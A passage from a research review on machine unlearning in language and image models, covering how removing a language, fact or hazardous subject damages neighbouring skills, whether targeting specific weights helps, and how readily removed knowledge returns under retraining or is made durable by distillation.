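Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on German, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on the other languages. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the German mean, and the formula turns it into −2, which is one standard deviation below the mean for the other languages. The method makes this replacement with a probability equal to the original value's likelihood under the German distribution divided by the sum of its likelihoods under both distributions, which is about 97% here. In the language test, the method adjusted the 5% of neurons whose means differed most.

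The results varied with the language removed:

- **English, Spanish and Hindi:** Neuron Adjust removed these without much harm to the other languages.
- **German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic:** removing any of these also caused a large drop in at least one other language.

Language families don't explain this split. Removing English was relatively harmless and removing German was not, although the two languages are closely related. Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic belong to three different families. Li, Sun and Weng suggest that the model uses some of the same neuron values for several languages. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 5% after each removal, so this usual test of general ability would not have revealed the damage to other languages. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical run may have done more harm.

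The other method, **Key Space Detection**, checks all the neurons in a layer together. It gives each neuron a range, which extends a set number of standard deviations either side of that neuron's mean on the forget set. If every neuron's value for a new input falls within its range, the program stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." This method preserved the other languages better and still blocked most of the target languages well.

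Key Space Detection works as a filter. Its success shows that a program can recognise German from a model's activations, but not that anyone could remove the model's ability to read German without harming its other languages. Neuron Adjust comes closer to testing removal because it interferes with the model's processing, and it was the method that harmed other languages.

The same study also found that the damage between two skills can be mostly one-way. An older method, Selective Pruning, deletes the neurons that matter most for one skill relative to another. It could remove mathematics while keeping Python coding, but when used to remove coding and keep mathematics, it made the models produce nonsense after deleting as few as 0.01% of their neurons.

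### Removing a fact in one language

Other multilingual studies remove facts, and a removed fact should be gone in every language. If a developer removes a private fact in English and the model still gives it in Spanish, the edit has failed. When the target is a language itself, spread to other languages is damage, as when removing German also harms Dutch.

Two papers from January 2026 tested this with translations of TOFU, a benchmark in which experimenters teach a model facts about 200 fictional authors and then try to remove some of those facts. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught the facts in ten languages to Aya Expanse, a model with 8 billion weights. They then removed the facts about two of the authors in one language at a time, using three methods based on the gradient or on preferences between answers.

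They conclude that forgetting stayed mostly within the language of the edit, but some of their examples show a good deal of spread to other languages. After an edit in English, the probability of the forgotten answers in Russian fell to 0.38 of its earlier level. After an edit in Russian, it fell to 0.20 in English. These per-token averages correspond to increases in loss of roughly 1.0 and 1.6 nats. Spread could also be stronger in one direction than the other. An edit in Farsi lowered the probability in Arabic to 0.31 of its earlier level, but an edit in Arabic had little effect in Farsi.

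Forgetting spread somewhat more between languages with similar grammar. The correlation between grammatical closeness and spread was 0.35–0.40, depending on the method, so closeness accounted for only about 12–16% of the variation. Similarity in how the languages sound predicted spread less well. The pairs of languages that affected each other were largely the same across methods.

Farashah and colleagues also measured how well the edited models predicted ordinary web text in each language, which is closer to testing the languages as skills. In four of the ten cases, the edit did the most harm to a language other than its own, so a developer who checked only the edited language would have missed the worst damage. Edits in Korean did the most harm to Japanese, edits in Hindi to Farsi, and edits in English or French to Indonesian.

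The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. Training the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a national stereotype reduced stereotyped answers in every language tested. This may be because the model learned a general habit of answering "Unknown". Farashah and colleagues had to add a penalty to stop the model from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions as well.

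### Shared and separate weights for the same fact

The other January paper, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that most unlearning methods failed to remove facts outside the language of the edit. The exception was UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck had developed themselves. It finds the directions in the weights that encode the target facts, then subtracts whatever those directions share with related tasks the model should keep:

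*t*′ = *t* − Σ [(*t*·*oⱼ*)/(*oⱼ*·*oⱼ*)] *oⱼ*

Here *t* is a direction for the target and the *oⱼ* are directions for the related tasks. UNLEARN then removes mostly the remaining part, *t*′, from the weights.

They counted a removal as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the edited model's answers from those of a model that had never learned the facts. They also measured utility, which combines nine scores for knowledge the model should keep. Their October follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), gives the full results. The table below shows its results for Llama 3, listing for each language whether the removal passed the test and then the share of the original utility lost.

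| Language of the edit | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Italian | Tested in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes, 3% | Yes, 14% | Yes, 15% | No, 31% |
| Spanish | Yes, 12% | Yes, 2% | Yes, 11% | No, 53% |
| Italian | Yes, 5% | Yes, 12% | Yes, 8% | No, 47% |
| Hindi | No, 31% | No, 36% | No, 35% | Yes, 6% |

Forgetting spread among the three European languages but not between them and Hindi. It did not always spread between related languages, though. In another model, Mixtral, removing facts in Spanish failed the test in Italian. The writing system also mattered, since removing facts from Llama 3 in English passed the test for Hindi in Latin letters but failed it for Hindi in its own script. Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the translations they checked, so translation errors are unlikely to explain these differences.

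The utility figures are more relevant to removing a skill. An edit in English reduced the model's utility by 3% in English and 31% in Hindi, yet in Hindi the model kept many of the facts the edit was meant to remove. An edit can therefore do serious damage in a distant language even when it hardly works there.

Gradient Difference appears to have been far more destructive. Lizzo and Heck report that after an edit in English, Llama 3 kept 94% of its utility in English, but its score in Spanish fell from 0.592 to 0.048. This fits the pattern in the German experiment, where training protected the language in the retain set and damaged others. But the size of the drop needs checking, because Llama 2, which had little ability in Spanish before the edit, scored 0.0483 after it, and several other scores for the two models are also nearly identical. Farashah and colleagues saw nothing as severe with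 the same method, although they removed information about two authors and Lizzo and Heck removed information about twenty.

Lizzo and Heck also compared the directions that UNLEARN found for the same facts in different languages. The directions overlapped heavily, but each language also had a smaller part of its own. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's own part affected only that language and slightly lowered its utility. This suggests that an edit aimed at the right weights could stay within one language. But the facts were fictional and the model had learned them in a short round of fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining may not separate as clearly into shared and language-specific parts.

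### One fish and its four siblings

An image classifier is a simpler case because the neighbours are known exactly. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, divided into 20 groups of five. Their classifier only had to name each picture's group. They tried to make it stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising the other four classes in the group as fish. The other 95 classes served as distant neighbours.

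They compared nine existing methods with one of their own. The table shows accuracy on new pictures, in percent, for five of the ten.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Four other fish classes | 95 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| Munba | 31.7 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

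DELETE almost completely removed the model's ability to recognise aquarium fish, but it also lowered accuracy on the four nearest classes, the other fish, by 77 points. Average accuracy over all 99 classes the model should have kept fell by only about 6 points, from 85% to 79%. None of the nine existing methods brought accuracy on aquarium fish below 10% while keeping accuracy on the other fish above 55%.

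Cheng and colleagues largely avoided this with a two-stage method. The first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish and holds the loss on the 95 distant classes steady, but doesn't protect the other fish. The second stage retrains the model on the other fish, using only the part of each update that leaves the losses on aquarium fish and the distant classes roughly unchanged.

A model can relearn some pictures of aquarium fish even if its average loss on them stays constant. Losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as losses of 0 and 10, but a loss of 0 means the model has relearned that picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the whole distribution of losses. Without it, accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 14.3%, and accuracy on the other fish reached 87.0%, higher than in the original model. The penalty lowered both, so even this method gave up some accuracy on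 the neighbours to forget more.

The result shows that forgetting does not always cause heavy damage to close neighbours. But the second stage needed labelled pictures of those neighbours, and a developer who can't list every subject close to hazardous biology would not have such labelled examples. The method also did less well when the neighbours were closer still. In a test on photographs of faces, the target was unsmiling women who were neither young nor wearing glasses, and the nearest neighbours were unsmiling women who were young or wore glasses. Accuracy on the target fell from 81% to 25%, while accuracy on the neighbours fell from 90% to 75%.

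## Why neighbouring skills are damaged

An edit meant to remove biology may also damage medicine because it was imprecise and changed weights that the model didn't use for biology. A developer who knew exactly where the model stored its biology knowledge could have avoided those weights. Alternatively, the model may use the same representations for both subjects, so that even a perfectly targeted edit would harm both. More precise edits require better tools for searching a finished model, but if the two subjects share representations, the developer may need a different model.

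### Editing the stage where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the choice of which part of a model to edit matters a good deal when removing facts. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research suggested that certain MLP layers look up the athlete and add the sport to the activations, and that other parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

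Most methods for locating a fact look for the parts of the model that have the largest effect on the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that these methods tend to select the extraction stage, where an edit leaves the stored fact in place. They instead trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they edited the same number of weights in parts chosen by other methods or at random.

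The edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice versions of the questions, where they beat edits to every other choice of parts by more than 40% in accuracy. They were also harder to undo. When the team retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts about the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits to parts chosen by causal tracing, a common search method.

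The benefit to neighbouring facts was much smaller. On a second collection of facts, edits outside the lookup layers changed the answers to similar but unrelated questions only slightly more often than edits within them. When the target was every athlete in one sport, which is closer to removing a topic, the choice of which parts to edit made little difference.

### Whether the right weights are needed

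Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, doubt that unlearning has to change a particular set of weights. They tested three published methods of locating facts about invented authors. Each method picked the 10% of MLP neurons that seemed most relevant, and unlearning then changed only those neurons' output weights. In both models, picking the neurons at random gave a better trade-off than any of the three methods.

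The search methods might have been poor, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew which neurons had learned the facts to be forgotten. They trained each model on the facts to keep, then taught it the facts to forget while updating only a random 10% of the neurons. They then removed those facts in two separate runs, changing only the neurons that had learned them in one and only a different random 10% in the other.

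The two versions did equally well. Lee and colleagues ran four unlearning methods on two models, with five random seeds each, and scored the whole trade-off curve from 0 to 1. The average scores differed by at most 0.007, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs could miss a small effect, but an effect this small would hardly help a developer.

Another, more direct edit trained the model to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing neurons that don't store the facts achieved this about as well as changing the ones that do. Other neurons can apparently compensate for a stored fact even when the neurons that store it are unchanged.

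Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable view of location. They took models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and continued their pretraining on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. (With 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise enough.) Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the details to remove and the details to keep went into different weights.

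This design lets an experimenter measure how well an unlearning method targets the right weights. **Localisation precision** is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Untargeted editing scores 0.5 and perfect targeting scores 1. When the target was email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of three ordinary methods. Yet it removed the addresses almost as well as a plain Gradient Difference edit that was given the right weights in advance. The informed edit scored 0.915, though a high score was expected because it was given those weights. It also preserved more of the retain set, and later fine-tuning recovered fewer addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO was equally resistant to recovery.

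This is weaker evidence that location matters than it looks, because the informed edit and SimNPO differ in their objectives as well as in which weights they change. Boglioni and colleagues did not run Gradient Difference on an equal number of wrong weights, the comparison Lee and colleagues made. The test also leaves out the closest neighbours, since the forget and retain sets always held different kinds of detail. Boglioni and colleagues chose this design because some methods did badly when both sets held the same kind.

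### How both sides could be right

The disagreement may be partly about what "location" means. Lee and colleagues drew both of their regions at random from the whole model, so each contained neurons from every stage of recall. Guo and colleagues compared one stage with another. The stage an edit changes could matter even if the choice of neurons within that stage does not. This would also fit the result for LOCUS, which did better when editing its selected parts than when editing random ones.

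The two sides also measured different things. Lee and colleagues scored the models' outputs straight after unlearning, while the other two teams also retrained the models. If an edit to the wrong weights merely suppresses a fact, the model's answers would at first look the same as after an edit to the right weights, but the fact would return more easily with retraining.

An experiment combining the two designs could settle this. It would store facts in known weights, apply one unlearning method to those weights in one model and to an equal number of other weights in a second, and then retrain both. If the facts came back faster in the second model, location would matter for how long forgetting lasts but not for the damage done during unlearning. If they came back equally fast, the advantage that Guo and colleagues found would need another explanation.

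Targeting the part of the model that holds a skill seems to do little to protect its neighbours. The most controlled test found no benefit to the retained facts, and in the German experiment, a LoRA confined to the matrix with the German piece still heavily damaged French. Location may matter partly because of what else uses the same parts. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced the pathways that a model uses to recall each fact, and found that facts that are hard to remove rely on longer and deeper pathways. When they filled the forget set with such facts, four unlearning methods removed less of it and did more harm elsewhere, with an average retain score 2.4 points lower than with the usual forget set. They suspect that the hard-to-remove facts are more entangled with everything else.

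### Why shared structure spreads damage

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how sharing causes damage in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. In linear regression, the prediction for an example is the dot product of the weights with the example's representation, a list of numbers. Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to remove one example with representation *f*. Every step changes the weights by some multiple of *f*, so the prediction for another example, *q*, shifts in proportion to *q*·*f*. The shift may bring that prediction closer to the right answer or take it further away. These effects nearly cancel on average, which leaves a term that depends on the square of the shift:

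extra loss on *q* ≈ *c*σ²(*q*·*f*)²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and *c* depends on *f* and on the size and number of the steps, but not on *q*. If all the representations have length 1, the damage to an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one is nine times the damage to an example with a similarity of 0.3. There is almost no damage to an example perpendicular to *f*.

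"Extra" here means compared with a model retrained without the deleted example. A model never trained on biology would probably be a little worse at medicine too, so the formula doesn't count that loss.

When the developer deletes many examples, their representations span a **forget subspace**, and the damage to *q* depends on how much of *q* lies inside it. Dolgova and Stich show this for a method that gives the deleted examples random labels. They also show that if training includes the whole retain set at the same time, the model in the limit recovers the right predictions on the retained examples, but it can still be wrong on new examples that have a component in the forget subspace. Bushnaq and Li and colleagues met a similar problem in practice, where training on a retain set did not protect neighbours outside it.

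They tested the idea on image classifiers, including one that had to unlearn half of its training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all the retained training pictures was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the retained couches was only 66.6%, compared with 99.7%. They then replaced the crude unlearning target with the predictions of a small model trained only on the nearest retained pictures, and accuracy on the retained couches rose to 97.4%. The fix was less successful on new pictures of couches, where accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model.

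The formula is derived for linear and logistic regression, where the representations stay fixed. A language model's representations change as it trains, so the formula needs to be tested on language models.

### Nearby facts in language models

RippleBench used a search tool to measure distance between articles and found more damage near the target. The theory, however, concerns distance inside the model, which *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) measured. The study compared a language model's answers to retained questions before and after unlearning. The answers deteriorated most for questions whose activations had been closest to those of the forget set.

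Xu and colleagues then used these distances to choose which retained examples to train on most often. In tests on facts about real people, favouring the nearest examples raised the retain score by about 6 points under two training algorithms and barely changed the amount forgotten. The resulting scores, 67.7 and 71.1, were still well below the original model's 87.6. *GONE* (2026), another study of facts in language models, reports a result that fits the same pattern, a 10% gap in the probability of the right answer between the quarter of retained facts least similar to the forget set and the quarter most similar.

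The effect of entanglement also depends on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) mapped which people, places and events occur together in a set of texts, and scored each question by how well connected its subjects were. Before unlearning, models answered the well-connected questions more accurately. Those facts were still the most likely to survive a method that trains the model to give generic answers, but gradient ascent made them the most likely to disappear in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. The correlations after gradient ascent were weak, at −0.14 to −0.25, and only concern connections within the removed topic. But if a retained subject used the same weights, the repeated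 changes would harm it too.

### Six models trained on the same text

Comparisons within one model can't establish that sharing causes the damage, because nearby facts may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as wording. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues tested the cause more directly by varying only the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using Selective Gradient Masking to confine what the models learned from biology articles to a few chosen weights. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The researchers never deleted the chosen weights, because they wanted masking only to separate biology from the other subjects. They put the ordinary training first because even a few masked steps scattered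 throughout would have separated the subjects strongly through absorption.

To check the separation, they ran passages on two subjects through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each passage. This turned each subject into a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The **Variance Entanglement Score** compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. A lower score means less entanglement.
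- **Maximum mean discrepancy** transforms the points mathematically and takes the squared distance between the averages of the two clouds. A higher value means less entanglement.
- The **sliced Wasserstein distance** projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. Again, a higher value means less entanglement.

On all three measures, models with more masking kept biology further apart from the other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fall into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. Biology separated from the adjacent set only about two-thirds as much as it did from the retain set, possibly because adjacent articles contain a good deal of unlabelled biology.

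Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, none of which trained on the adjacent set. Weighted Gradient Ascent works like Gradient Difference but concentrates on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight Divergence Regularization trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values. The third was RMU. The table compares the less entangled models with the model without masking, at the point where forget loss has risen by 0.4 nats.

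| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | About 1.3 times lower, within overlapping error ranges | Lower, within overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The Weighted Gradient Ascent result on the adjacent set is the most direct evidence on whether neighbouring skills can survive. Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science fell to about a quarter, even though nothing protected them during unlearning. The RMU result is harder to interpret. RMU did little damage to any of the models, and its damage to the retain set was about a hundredth of that from Weight Divergence Regularization. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on the adjacent set were therefore too small to detect. The model with 20% masking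 also broke the pattern for RMU on the retain set, doing about as well as the less entangled models.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, since masking may have altered other properties of the models. Masking gathers biology into a few weights as well as separating its representations, so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish damage caused by poorly targeted unlearning from damage caused by shared representations. They also trained only one model for each amount of masking, and their five repeated runs covered only the unlearning.

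The models' different starting points also make the damage hard to compare. When Shilov and colleagues used masking throughout training, their model was already poor at biology before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues measured damage as the rise from each model's own starting loss, which leaves out any ability lost during training. The same rise of 0.4 nats may also mean that a weaker model lost a larger share of its knowledge.

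### What this means for the three views

The six models learned from the same articles, and the same methods then removed the same subject, yet the damage differed between models. Much of it evidently depended on how each model happened to store biology and medicine, not only on the nature of the subjects, and training can change how they are stored. This is the most direct support so far for the view that developers should separate subjects during training. Boglioni and colleagues also lean towards separation. They accept that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to chosen weights.

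Precise editing after training remains possible, but its success will vary between models. Bushnaq's German edit may have spared French because that model happened to keep the two languages fairly separate, and the same edit could fail in a model that did not. Finding the right weights is therefore only part of the task. The more promising methods, such as LOCUS, are also designed to avoid the directions that other skills use. A less entangled model has fewer of these directions to avoid.

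Protecting a neighbouring skill limits forgetting more when the two skills' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a developer removes the part of each forgetting step that lies along the neighbouring skill's gradient, much as LOCUS does. If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, the modified step still achieves 87% as much forgetting as an unmodified step of the same size. If they are 10 degrees apart, it achieves only 17%. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves a related result. It shows that, under a certain condition, no single update can both forget as much as the developer requires and keep the damage within a set limit. Meeting both demands becomes harder as the developer requires more forgetting.

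A weaker version of the view that some skills cannot be separated could still be true. The theorem applies to one step on a given model, so it doesn't rule out a different model in which the same update would be possible. But about a quarter of the damage to the adjacent subjects remained even in the least entangled models, and nobody knows whether better training could remove it. The experiment measured only how well small models predict encyclopedia articles, and practical skills may be harder to separate.

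## Whether a removed skill comes back

A removed skill can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. When Jin and colleagues trained their edited models to follow instructions, some of the removed knowledge of hazardous biology came back.

Hong, Yu and colleagues point out in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that most evaluations test behaviour, so they overlook knowledge left in the weights, which someone could use to recover what the edit was meant to erase. Reading the weights directly would be better, but large models are far from interpretable, as *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* observes. Researchers therefore rely on relearning tests.

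### Facts that retraining brought back

The history of these tests owes a good deal to Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the edit works, the edited weights should look the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would have if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols:

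*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *θ* stands for the original weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning and *Y* for the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. The facts were unrelated in the sense that knowing the year of one event doesn't help to guess the exact year of another. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, those facts must still have been in the weights, because retraining can't have supplied them.

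Facts learned in pretraining mostly came back after retraining. Deeb and Roger tested Gradient Difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. After retraining, the edited models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still have a ratio of 42%, and a ratio of 88% would mean that about 79% of the lead over chance had returned. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates remained high after retraining.

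Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented facts. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then tried to remove them. In the first version of the paper the birthdays came back too, but a reviewer's comments led them to discover that the data gave some names two different birthdays. After they fixed this error, the ratio was below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31% accuracy at best, so the two low ratios are close to what complete removal would produce.

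Roger concludes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This warning is based on one dataset, but it applies to much of the evidence on location and languages, which came from experiments with invented authors who appeared only in the models' fine-tuning data.

Passing this test doesn't prove removal, because if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tested a mild version of this with a model that still held the birthdays but had learned to hide particular ones. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test did detect them.

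A more serious limit is that the test needs independent facts, and the parts of a skill aren't independent. Someone who relearns half of German grammar will find the other half easier. Deeb and Roger make the same point about coding. Roger is more hopeful, since writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a developer might be able to remove much like a fact. But a commenter replied that models may store arbitrary facts and skills in different kinds of circuit, so the two might respond differently to unlearning.

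### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Deeb and Roger object that the number of training steps a model takes to recover a subject means little by itself, because retraining on the whole subject teaches it again as well as uncovering any knowledge that remained. The number has to be compared with how many steps a model that never saw the subject needs to learn it.

The children's-story experiment of Roland and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. They compared filtering, GRAM's removable modules and separate LoRAs with an unlearning method called **MaxEnt**, short for maximising entropy. MaxEnt trains a finished model to make its predictions on the forget set as even as possible:

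total = (distance from even predictions on the forget set) + λ × (ordinary loss on the retain set)

The distance is a KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability, so that its loss is at chance level. The parameter λ sets how strongly the method protects the retain set.

The table gives the average compute ratio on the removed story topics. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts stories on those topics as well as an ordinary model does. The retraining used only about 33,000 tokens per topic.

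| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate LoRAs | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models improved by 0.09 although they had never seen the removed topics. GRAM improved by the same amount, so its rise doesn't show that knowledge of those topics remained after the module was removed. MaxEnt rose by 0.14 and ended almost level with the ordinary model. The LoRAs' figures are low partly because the models are weaker, with a ratio on general stories of 0.84, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

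The results were similar for models with 800 million weights and more realistic subjects. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly the length of four novels and 1.3% of what an ordinary model had been trained on for that subject. This reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but much less of the effect of filtering, the LoRA branches or GRAM.

GRAM's resistance to retraining depends on how strictly it separates the subjects. In the story models, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a removable topic could also update the shared weights. When it never did, the removed topics reached a compute ratio of 0.78 after retraining. When it always did, they reached 0.97, about the same as with MaxEnt. A developer who relaxes the separation to make the full model better at virology therefore makes virology easier to restore after deletion.

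Larger models appeared to recover less, at least partly because the retraining budget stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. That budget was about a fifth of the training text on each subject for the smallest model, with 50 million weights, but only about a five-hundredth for the largest, with 5 billion. The trend is reassuring about attackers with a fixed supply of text, but it is weak evidence about those who can collect more for a larger model.

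### How much biology a model must read again

Shilov and colleagues retrained each of their Wikipedia models until it could predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model could, rather than for a fixed amount of training. They counted the biology tokens this took.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
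| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The biology articles in the training data contained about 137 million tokens in total. The filtered and masked models needed training on the equivalent of about two-thirds of that, and the RMU model only a tenth, so RMU had evidently left most of the biology in place. The sevenfold gap between the masked and RMU models is large, but the difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is too small to support much of a conclusion.

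The masked model may have resisted relearning biology partly because it was slightly worse than the filtered models at general knowledge, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier versions of the filtered models, saved when their general knowledge was only as good as the masked model's. This time the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, and it was more resistant than the strictly filtered one only for roughly the first 26 million tokens.

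The masked model's loss on biology also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially. Masking's advantage over filtering therefore nearly disappears in this test. Matching a weak filter is still a good result for a model trained on every biology article in the training set.

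Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on medicine and found that the amount of retraining needed depended heavily on the type of filter. In models with 1.8 billion weights, retraining took 1.5 times as many tokens after filtering whole documents as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking the loss on single tokens, and 13 times as many after replacing tokens. (The paper's introduction rounds the last figure to ten.) The RMU model recovered first even though it started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models. A high loss straight after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how long the forgetting will last.

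The figure of 1.5 for document filtering looks low beside the Wikipedia result, where even the weak filter resisted relearning six times as long as RMU. The document filter in the medical experiment probably let more medical text through. A model that already knows some medicine has less to relearn, so the number of tokens needed depends on how much the filter removed as well as how hard the removed knowledge is to restore.

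Larger models also needed less retraining, as a proportion of their pretraining, to recover the medical knowledge, whichever method had removed it. The proportion fell fastest for RMU. If these trends continue, the gap between filtering and unlearning will widen in larger models, but the proportion will fall for every method.

The main result for hazardous biology itself comes from *Deep Ignorance*. According to Rathi and Radford, its filtered model, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted retraining ten times as well as the best safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness.

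### Training a fresh student on a suppressed teacher

All the durable results so far come from models whose developers planned the removal before or during pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to get similar durability after pretraining (they are a different team from the one behind *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*). Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers already use it widely to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

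The team worked with two pairs of skills:

- **Languages:** a model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each. The aim was to remove Korean and keep English.
- **Arithmetic:** a model with 300 million weights learned the four basic operations, as equations and as word problems. The aim was to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

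For each pair they also trained a model that never saw the unwanted skill, which they call the oracle. To test whether matching the oracle's behaviour is enough to remove a skill, they fine-tuned the full model until its predictions on both skills almost matched the oracle's. Judged by its behaviour, the model had forgotten Korean, but when they retrained it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

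Next they trained a new model, the student, from random weights to match the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The student and the fine-tuned model gave nearly the same outputs, but only the fine-tuned model still had Korean in its weights.

In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They applied Gradient Difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the full model, then trained a new student model to copy the result. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, almost exactly the loss from guessing at random among about 256,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Retraining the teacher would quickly have undone this change.

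The student is harder to retrain because it learns only from the teacher's predictions. It still reads Korean text during distillation, but the teacher's predictions for that text are nearly even and contain almost nothing to learn, so any Korean left in the teacher's weights isn't passed on to the student. The developer also doesn't need to sort the training data. Lee and colleagues used labels for less than 0.01% of it, just enough to unlearn the skill in the teacher.

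Each model was then retrained on the removed skill, with up to about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic, and judged by its worst result over several runs. With all three unlearning methods, the students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers. Some relearned it at close to the same speed as the model that had never seen it.

In the arithmetic experiments, removing multiplication and division also damaged addition and subtraction. The original model got about 87% right on each pair of operations. The MaxEnt teacher got 1.3% right on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher kept more of the removed skill (6.8%) and less of the neighbouring one (62%), and its student was less resistant to retraining than the others. A student that copies a damaged teacher has little chance of recovering the neighbouring skill, so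 distillation makes the removal last but doesn't make it more precise.

English and Korean are easy to separate because they have different scripts and share little vocabulary. The model knew no third language, so this experiment couldn't test for damage to Japanese, the language most harmed when Farashah and colleagues edited facts in Korean.

### The cost of distillation

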